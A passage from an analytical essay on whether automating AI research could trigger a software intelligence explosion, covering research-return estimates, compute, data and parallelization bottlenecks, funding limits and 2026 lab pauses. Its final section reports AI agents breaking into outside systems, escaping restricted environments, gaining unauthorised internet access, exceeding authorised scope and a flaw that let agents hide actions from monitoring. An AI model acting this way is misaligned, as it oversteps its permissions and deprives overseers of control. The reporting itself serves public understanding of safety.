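The outcome now depends on how λ compares with β. If λ is larger, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and the growth rate keeps falling, although A never stops rising.

The equation already includes the effect that Thorstad's fishing pond illustrates, since any β above zero makes ideas harder to find. Progress can still accelerate while research productivity falls year after year, provided that each improvement brings in enough new researchers, so falling productivity doesn't by itself show that the loop would fade.

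In Bloom's chip figures, for example, an 18-fold rise in effort, or about 4.2 doublings, produced 21.5 doublings of the number of transistors, so r was about 5. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip designers, the loop would have accelerated sharply despite the fall in productivity. That figure is not an estimate for AI, though. Bloom and his colleagues measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when only labour increases. Returns to research may also be much lower in AI software than they were in chips.

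### What the historical data show

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three subfields of AI. They measured effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with estimates of how fast the software had improved. For example, if the number of papers doubled every 12 months and software quality doubled every 8 months, each doubling of effort would bring 1.5 doublings of quality, so r would be 1.5.

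Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The true value for language models should lie between 1.07 and 3.21 with 90% probability. The ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, and both include values at which progress would fade.

These ranges also assume that paper counts are a good measure of research effort, which Ho and Whitfill doubt. Today's language models use "residual connections", a design feature that owes much to work in computer vision, but a count of papers on language leaves that work out. It also leaves out the many people at AI companies who train models without publishing anything.

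They therefore tried a different measure, based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while software quality across the field roughly tripled each year. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of about two-thirds, close to its share of the research budget. They used continuous growth rates, which are 0.85 for staff, 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for software, and these imply

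r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The data have not settled the question in either direction, because a reasonable change in how one measures effort can move the answer from above 1 to just below it.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues worked out what the more favourable estimates would mean by averaging Ho and Whitfill's figures for the three subfields. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling would take about 76% as long as the last.

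The first doubling is assumed to take 4.5 months, starting when AI systems have taken over all the research. That figure is a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of training.

| Doubling | How long it takes | Time since full automation | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 2.3 times |
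| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 months | 16 months | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17 months | 11 times |

The growth rate passes ten times its starting value between the eighth and ninth doublings, after about 17 months. A year of software progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks.

The result depends on λ and β separately as well as on r. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data cannot determine the individual exponents, and they call a λ above 1 unrealistic, because doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the speed of progress. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, β is 0.72 and each doubling takes 82% as long as the one before. Progress then reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months instead of 17, which is still fast.

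Making software progress ten times faster would also speed up overall AI progress by less than ten times. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes in its simulations that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from using more compute. If that is right and the stock of compute stops growing, a tenfold speedup in software progress would make overall AI progress about five times as fast as it has been recently.

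If r were slightly below 1, the loop would fade only slowly. With r = 0.96, as in the OpenAI calculation, and with λ = 1 and the same first doubling of 4.5 months, each doubling would take about 3% longer than the last. Nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, would take just under four years. Progress would slow throughout, and there would be no intelligence explosion, but people living through it might not notice the difference for a while. The slowdown would be much more obvious if r were 0.5. With λ = 1, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, and the ninth alone would last 96 years.

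### Why the estimates of r could be wrong

The most worrying reason to think that r is too high is that compute grew rapidly over the same period as research effort. Some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs and fairly small ones in little runs. If developers could find or use such ideas only because they had more chips every year, part of what looks like a return to research was really a return to hardware. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower. (Ho and Whitfill calculate that one standard way of allowing for scarce compute would cut all their estimates to a third, which puts every one of them below 1.)

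Other omissions may make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, and leave out gains from later training and from the tools that developers build around a model. Including those gains would raise r. Including academic research might also raise it, because universities have probably added people and computers more slowly than companies have, and slower growth in effort for the same growth in quality means a higher return.

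It is also unclear how to count intelligence. The model represents progress mainly as a growing number of researchers, which is why Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. If a brilliant researcher can do work that no number of mediocre ones could, the equation understates the value of smarter systems. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case replacing A with intelligence would lower r.

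The equation may not hold at these speeds. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an automated workforce could grow a hundredfold within months or years. The equation also puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. It implies that enough researchers could improve software by any amount in five minutes, even though they would have to wait for the results of experiments. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the existing quality of software limits how much a sudden increase in researchers can add. This version is more realistic but harder to estimate.

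Ho and Whitfill conclude that new experiments would help more than further analysis of the same data. One could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software, or test how often a method that works in small training runs also works in large ones. Only a few companies can afford the second kind of test at the largest scale.

Even a perfect estimate of r today would not show how long an acceleration could last. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits, and that the tenfold pace requires r to stay near its estimated level throughout those 17 months.

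### Can the curve go vertical?

If the doubling times in Chan and colleagues' example kept shrinking at the same rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months. The equation goes from a tenfold pace of progress to infinite software quality in about two months, which suggests that it leaves something out. According to Ord, the missing factor is the generation time, which is the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once.

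In the growth equation, every tiny improvement speeds up research immediately, but real feedback comes in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the noise grows in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to cross the room. For AI, the jumps may be months apart, because an improved system can't do research until somebody has trained and deployed it.

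The delay matters a great deal. The table compares Chan and colleagues' example with a case that has the same λ, β and initial growth rate, but in which improved systems join the research only once every three months. A starts at 1.

| Months since full automation | A with instant feedback | A with three-month steps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 13 | 5.2 |
| 18 | about 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 | infinite since month 19 | about 110 |
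| 30 | | about 2,000 |

With three-month steps, progress still accelerates. Software quality rises by about 40% in the first step and more than fivefold in the tenth. But quality cannot become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of steps come before that date and each adds a finite amount. This holds however large the gains become, as long as the generation time cannot fall below some minimum.

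Ord proves a general version of this. In a loop that advances in steps, A becomes infinite at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to infinity. The generation times therefore have to fall towards zero quickly enough. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, about 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years. But the total time still grows without limit, so A stays finite at every date, however large the improvements are. If the *n*th generation takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, which is only slightly less, infinitely many generations fit into about 101 years. A then becomes infinite even if each generation adds less than the one before, provided the improvements still add up to infinity.

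In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI systems that repeatedly shorten the training of their successors. Ord shows that if this could continue forever, it would satisfy his condition on generation times. None of the three thinks it could. Developers might redesign the tools around a model in seconds, but the benefits of changing those tools alone would probably run out quickly. Better pretraining takes months. Ord expects each kind of loop to reach a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

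Many growth curves rise faster than any exponential but stay finite at every date. In double-exponential growth, for example, A might go from 10 to 100, 10,000 and 100 million in successive years. The number of zeros doubles every year, but A never becomes infinite. This kind of growth requires a rather special equation if feedback is instant, but if each generation takes some minimum time, it happens whenever the absolute gain per generation rises more than in proportion to A. Ord therefore treats it as the default form of explosive growth, although the usual growth equation with r above 1 cannot produce it.

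He also finds a milder course plausible, in which progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can manage. As AI systems take over, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth settles into a much faster exponential if each generation improves on the last by a fixed percentage. Eventually the improvements run out and growth tapers off.

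All this makes early measurements hard to interpret. Ord points out that AI capabilities could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on forever without rising vertically, though many people would conclude from those first three months that a vertical rise was under way. Whether a curve goes vertical depends on its whole future course, so returns measured over a limited period cannot prove or rule out a vertical rise. They are still evidence, and Ord suggests that governments could ask leading AI companies to report their generation times as well.

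Thorstad therefore has good reason to reject Bostrom's curve, which goes to infinity after 18 months. But even a constant tenfold speed-up could bring many of the changes that worry Ord.

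## Could computing power, data, human-only tasks or waiting time hold it back?

The growth equation has only one input, research effort, which is assumed to rise in step with the quality of the software. A real developer also needs chips for experiments, data for training, time for training runs to finish and, for now, people to do whatever the machines can't. If any of these stays fixed while the number of AI researchers multiplies, the extra researchers may just end up waiting for it.

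Computer engineers have a formula for this problem, Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job goes S times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job goes

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

times faster. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies this to science. If AI speeds up 40% of the work 90-fold, the whole gets only about 65% faster. Infinitely fast AI would raise that to 67%, because the other 60% would take as long as ever.

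Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of a task stays the same size and that more of the fast part can't make up for it. Both assumptions can be disputed in the case of AI research.

### Chips for experiments

Automated researchers and their experiments both need chips to run. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, but may not let those chips run more of the experiments that matter.

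Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one replaces the other, and 1 is the dividing line. A standard formula for research effort, with equal weight on compute C and researchers L, is

E = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Suppose the number of researchers multiplies while the chips for experiments stay the same:

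| σ | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | With 1 million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 times | about 250,000 times |
| 1 (the dividing line) | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 times | just under 2 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | no change | no change |

Thinking can partly replace computing power. Researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, drop the unpromising ones and try ideas on a small scale first. People who expect thinking and computing power to be complements reply that researchers eventually have to test their ideas, which takes computing power.

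Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates under the usual condition, r above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, for example above 3 if compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if discoveries get easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because it would mean a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

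They tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, and these companies did. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that compute and researchers are strong substitutes. At that value, each doubling of pay relative to the price of compute goes with a roughly sixfold rise in compute per employee.

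Whitfill and Wu then reran the analysis, counting experiments close to the size of a frontier training run (one for a developer's most advanced model) instead of raw compute. If the best model takes ten times as much compute as its predecessor, each of these experiments also takes ten times as much. The cost of such an experiment therefore rose faster than the cost of a researcher, even though compute got cheaper. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make researchers and frontier experiments perfect complements.

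The two versions give estimates of σ at opposite ends of the table, even though they cover the same companies and years. Better software would not remove the limit in the second version, because it reduces the computing power needed for the experiment and the frontier run in the same proportion. If the stock of chips were fixed, a developer could run only as many frontier-sized experiments a year as before, and a million new researchers would have to share them.

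The second estimate depends heavily on an assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, so the data cannot show whether companies ran more or fewer. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The staff figures also include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu themselves urge caution, and neither estimate is strong evidence.

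The main question is whether experiments must get larger as frontier training runs do. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs and may learn to do it better, though small runs may also be a poor guide to what works at ever larger scales. If a run a thousandth of the frontier size is informative enough, a developer can do a thousand experiments with the computing power of one frontier run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time gain like this, though large, doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. For that, extrapolation would have to keep improving as the number of researchers grew.

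Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. This would be an inexpensive way to learn more.

### Algorithms that need ever larger training runs

A fixed stock of chips could also hold back progress if the best new algorithms help only in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved.

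Most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half the training compute. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7. Even after adding other improvements from the literature, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

Much of the rest seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network for processing text, and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. When they extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2017, it was about 77-fold. The other change that mattered more at large scale was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Extrapolating to 2023, they found that these two changes together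 gave a gain of about 1,300-fold, out of the total of 3,360-fold that they could reconstruct.

That is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. But if the pattern holds, some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of discoveries came from a few old ones that helped more as developers bought more chips.

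Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = training compute × (algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller)

If training compute is 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising quality from 100 to a million adds nothing. If progress worked this way, automated researchers might keep inventing better algorithms, but nobody would benefit from them until more chips arrived.

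They also reply that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as universities already do. This is plausible, though nobody knows how many such algorithms exist. A stock of chips fixed at today's size would also be large enough to get most of the benefit from the transformer. The developer would lose only the improvements that need still larger runs.

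### Data that machines can and cannot make for themselves

Early in training, language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers also pay people to demonstrate tasks for models to imitate, but people may have little to demonstrate to a system that is already better at the task.

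In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way around this. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and the developer trains the model on the results. If 3 out of 1,000 attempted proofs pass the check, the developer has three correct proofs that no person had to write. Human ability doesn't limit this method, provided that the model sometimes succeeds and the checker is reliable.

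Much of AI research offers similar feedback. An AI system can change the training code, run it and see whether the new model learns faster. In biology, getting an answer may require growing cells or treating patients. A computer that takes one second to test a program can do 86,400 tests in a day, one after another. If each round of animal experiments takes three months, a laboratory gets through four rounds a year. It can run many experiments at once, but it must wait for the results of one round before using them to plan the next. Biological results are also noisier, so researchers learn less from each.

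A lack of data could therefore hold back broad abilities while the narrow ones that improve algorithms advance quickly, as Cunningham and colleagues warn. Progress in the narrow abilities might still improve the broad ones. For example, a system that was very good at optimising algorithms might discover one that learns from far fewer examples, which would help in biology too.

Researchers disagree about how much data has mattered so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Some of those gains, such as those from filtering bad text out of the training set, can be made only once. Developers can probably keep creating new practice problems for longer, especially with help from AI systems. Others argue that most new algorithms let a model learn more from the same data. If so, data may never become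 the bottleneck.

In AI research, a system can find out in minutes whether a change helps a small model, but finding out whether it helps a frontier model takes longer and requires more chips. The shortage of chips for experiments could therefore also cause a shortage of useful data.

### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose AI systems do everything in AI research except choose which problems to work on, and this choice makes up 10% of the work. By Amdahl's law, research can go at most ten times faster. Economists know this as the Baumol effect. As some tasks become quick and cheap, the slow ones take up a growing share of the total time and cost, until they set the overall pace. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) finds that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks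 are.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) suggests that part of the work will always remain. AI removes the incidental difficulties of a project, on this view, but the essential part, which it calls novelty, still falls to people. It may be right about current systems. To put a permanent limit on AI research, though, the human share would have to stop shrinking at some point, and how quickly it shrinks makes an enormous difference:

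| Share of tasks that only people can do | Maximum speed-up if tasks cannot replace one another at all | Maximum speed-up if they partly can (σ = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

The table assumes that AI labour is unlimited and that people move to the remaining tasks as machines take over the others. σ measures how well one research task can substitute for another, for example when extra analysis makes up for a weaker choice of problem. The right-hand column uses a formula and a central value from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

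Tadepalli's complaint about the growth equation is that it treats research as one big pool of effort. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separated two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work each chip gets done on those tasks. Suppose that a 1% rise in software quality raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share by μ%. With λ and β as in the growth equation, and with chips and human researchers fixed, the acceleration sustains itself only if

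λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

The first condition is close to the familiar r above 1. The second requires the human-only share to shrink quickly enough. Neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other. If efficiency rises quickly but the human-only share barely moves, the tasks that only people can do hold up the research. If AI learns to do nearly every task but becomes no more efficient, a fixed number of machines has to cover more tasks and can't keep up as discoveries get harder. AI never has to do *all* the research, because the human-only share can fall to 1%, 0.1% and so on without reaching zero.

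Tadepalli estimated capability from the length of the longest tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This length, measured by how long the tasks take humans, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46% of the growth to software and the rest to more compute. He then assumed that AI can do every research task up to this length and none beyond it, and calculated from the spread of task lengths that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. These figures give a return on capability of 3.45, and anything above 1 is enough.

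Output per chip has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading AI companies has risen about 2.4-fold. Efficiency is therefore growing only slightly faster than the research effort behind it, a return of 1.07.

Both figures are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published estimates. In another 37% of draws, capability grew fast enough but efficiency didn't, and the reverse happened in only 7%. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore reduce the uncertainty most.

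If this is right, any tasks that will always need a human are a smaller obstacle than slow gains in efficiency. But this conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI because of their length. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and choosing a good research direction may be difficult for reasons largely unrelated to how long it takes. If AI could never learn 5% of the tasks, the self-sustaining acceleration would eventually end, but research could still become 20 times faster in the harshest case, or about 2,200 times faster with σ at 0.61.

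Tadepalli acknowledges a bigger gap. The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out those used for experiments and training, so the 49% doesn't reflect the problems that worry Whitfill and Wu or Gundlach and colleagues.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes more of the economy in its model, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1% better software raises the rate at which people find software improvements by 0.6% and chip improvements by 0.5%, and that 1% better chips raise the rate for chips by 0.6% and for software by 0.5%. Neither sector could keep accelerating alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both get 1% better, improvements in each arrive 1.1% faster, and because 1.1 is above 1, the growth rate rises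 in both.

Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, and bottlenecks don't change this result if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Here, a singularity means infinite growth in finite time, which physics forbids, so something missing from the model would have to slow growth before then.

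Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would constrain progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, which could produce a short spurt of progress. For example, if two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half, and then gains stop until AI can improve the other process too.

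### Waiting for training runs and for one another

Training runs of three months or more set a minimum time between generations of AI. By Ord's reasoning, this minimum rules out infinite growth but not very fast growth, so it matters how much developers could shorten the runs.

Improving a model doesn't always require retraining it from scratch. It can be trained further on new problems or given better tools. But changing the network's basic design usually means starting again, so the most radical improvements may be the slowest to use. Chan and colleagues list repeated improvement of the same model and more efficient training among the ways around long training runs, but they consider it unclear how far either can go.

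If training becomes eight times as efficient, a developer can repeat a 90-day run in about 11 days, which produces the same model sooner but not a better one. It can instead train for the full 90 days, with the effect of using eight times as much computing power, or for 22 days, with the effect of using about twice as much. In the published cases so far, AI has made training only modestly more efficient. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1%, which would take less than a day off a 90-day run.

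Even if training were quick, there might be a limit to how many researchers could usefully work at once, and the growth equation doesn't include this limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from the fact that making the same discovery twice is worth no more than making it once. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different things at the same time and then combine the results.

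He sees two such limits in AI research. Some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but may not shorten any of them. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work and keep up with one another's findings. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that the communication a team needs grows with the square of its size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a million AI researchers would form about 500 billion.

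AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones. A new copy can start out knowing everything another copy knows, and copies can exchange code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers that can work together. But identical copies also have the same blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

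The long-run outcome depends on how quickly better technology raises the limit. Suppose that while the technology itself improves tenfold, the available research effort grows a thousandfold. If the limit also rises at least a thousandfold, it has no effect. If the limit rises a hundredfold, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only tenfold, automation may speed up growth without ever causing an explosion.

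Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion, but hardly anyone has tried to measure this limit. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. METR has tried something similar with increasing budgets. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its agents' gains were cheap at first but roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The extra effort could have been wasted, or the easy improvements could have run out, and Trammell's experiment would have to distinguish between these explanations.

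### Which bottlenecks could stop an explosion?

A shortage of chips for experiments is the most serious threat to a software-driven explosion. If experiments and researchers are strong complements, so that more researchers can't make up for too few experiments, research effort has a ceiling even when AI does all the work. Progress could stall in much the same way if better algorithms need ever larger training runs, or if AI never learns some core tasks. If efficiency improves too slowly, the loop of AI improving AI would fade even if AI could learn every task.

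An explosion that included chip production might overcome the limits on experiments, training runs and efficiency, because AI systems could help to design and make more chips. It would be slower than an explosion in software alone, because factories and power stations take time to build. If there are some tasks that AI never learns, more chips would not remove the limit those tasks place on the speed of research, but that limit may be too high to matter much. Research that was permanently 20 times faster would fit a decade of progress into six months, which would meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion even though research was no longer accelerating. Research that could only reach twice its present speed would fall far short of that definition.

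Long training runs and limits on working in parallel are more likely to delay an explosion than to stop it. The exception is Trammell's slowest case, in which the number of researchers who can usefully work together rises too slowly for growth to keep accelerating.

A lack of data would mostly determine which fields the explosion happened in. Mathematics, programming and parts of AI research could get far ahead of medicine, which would still have to wait for clinical trials.

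## Would money, politics or caution stop it?

Even if AI systems could keep improving their successors, people might be unable to pay for the process or might decide not to run it. Chalmers calls these obstacles situational and motivational defeaters. They affect only whether a singularity is practically possible and how likely it is. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic raised more money in its initial public offering than any company before it, and in the same weeks it chose to postpone a training run.

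### Running out of economy

The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, while AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Investors fund much of these companies' spending, so budgets depend largely on what investors expect AI to earn later.

Investors have kept funding AI companies so far. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Money is also going directly into AI that improves AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* describes Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for self-improving AI, and Discovery Loop, which Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean is starting to automate machine-learning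 research.

The economist Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argues that developers could "run out of GDP", because the economy may grow too slowly to support ever larger research budgets. If annual spending started at $81.3 billion and tripled every year, it would reach about $59 trillion after six years and exceed the size of the world economy, roughly $120 trillion, a year later. Cheaper chips would delay this only slightly.

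AI could overcome this limit by making the economy grow faster, but there is little sign of that yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

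Halperin's argument seems right about the long run, since no budget can triple forever. It is a much weaker argument against an explosion that starts soon. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace rises tenfold within 17 months without any new chips. A crash in AI shares could cut budgets long before the size of the economy limited them, but the chips companies had already bought would still work.

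### Electricity, memory and neighbours

Electricity would run short on a similar schedule. The total computing power of the world's AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and their energy efficiency is doubling every 2.7 years. If both trends continue, the chips' electricity use would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Forethought estimates that they used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity in 2025, so at that growth rate they would need all of it within six to eight years. If efficiency doubled every year instead, they would need all of it within about 14 years.

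AI chips also depend on very fast memory, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. New memory factories take years to build, so supply can't rise quickly when demand jumps.

Local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. That sum is only slightly more than Anthropic raised in one share sale, and a company that loses one site can look for another. The total stock of chips has kept growing rapidly, so local opposition has probably delayed or moved some of the growth without stopping it.

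These limits would most hinder an intelligence explosion that needs ever more chips. They would hinder a software-driven one only if developing better software required larger experiments or training runs.

### Developers that stopped on purpose

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but they didn't ask for a pause.

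Two of these companies then slowed down anyway, at least in part:

| When (2026) | Developer | What it stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run also waited until 28 August | In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | To improve security and alignment, after its models had breached three real organisations during tests |
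| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November | Anthropic | The start of its next model's pretraining, for at least six weeks | To protect the model from theft and improve its alignment |

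OpenAI and Anthropic announced the August pauses themselves, and Reuters reported the shelved release on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, according to its account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some got out of their restricted environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

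That did not settle whether the systems were safe. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, announced in October that they had found further weaknesses during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

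OpenAI's two training pauses delayed development slightly. They added up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, and the first was only partial.

Anthropic's delay was longer and also redirected some of the work. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the delay on 30 November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted it. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to work such as security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for part of the lost time.

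Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. The delay itself is probably genuine, because Anthropic had already told investors about it in October, in a document where false statements carry legal risk. But the company kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

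### Why a pause by one company may only delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development but against stopping it. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits, he thinks people can build it safely, and authoritarian states might otherwise build it first. He also describes six weeks as a substantial delay, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

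The same closeness limits what one company's restraint can achieve, because a company acting alone can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival carries on at its usual speed. If the leader pauses for six weeks, the world's most advanced model arrives six weeks late. If it pauses for a year, the rival catches up after two months, and the other ten months of the pause don't delay the frontier any further.

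Endorsing a slower pace in general evidently did not stop a company from releasing its next model. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the heads of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay.

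OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, makes a similar complaint. It says that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

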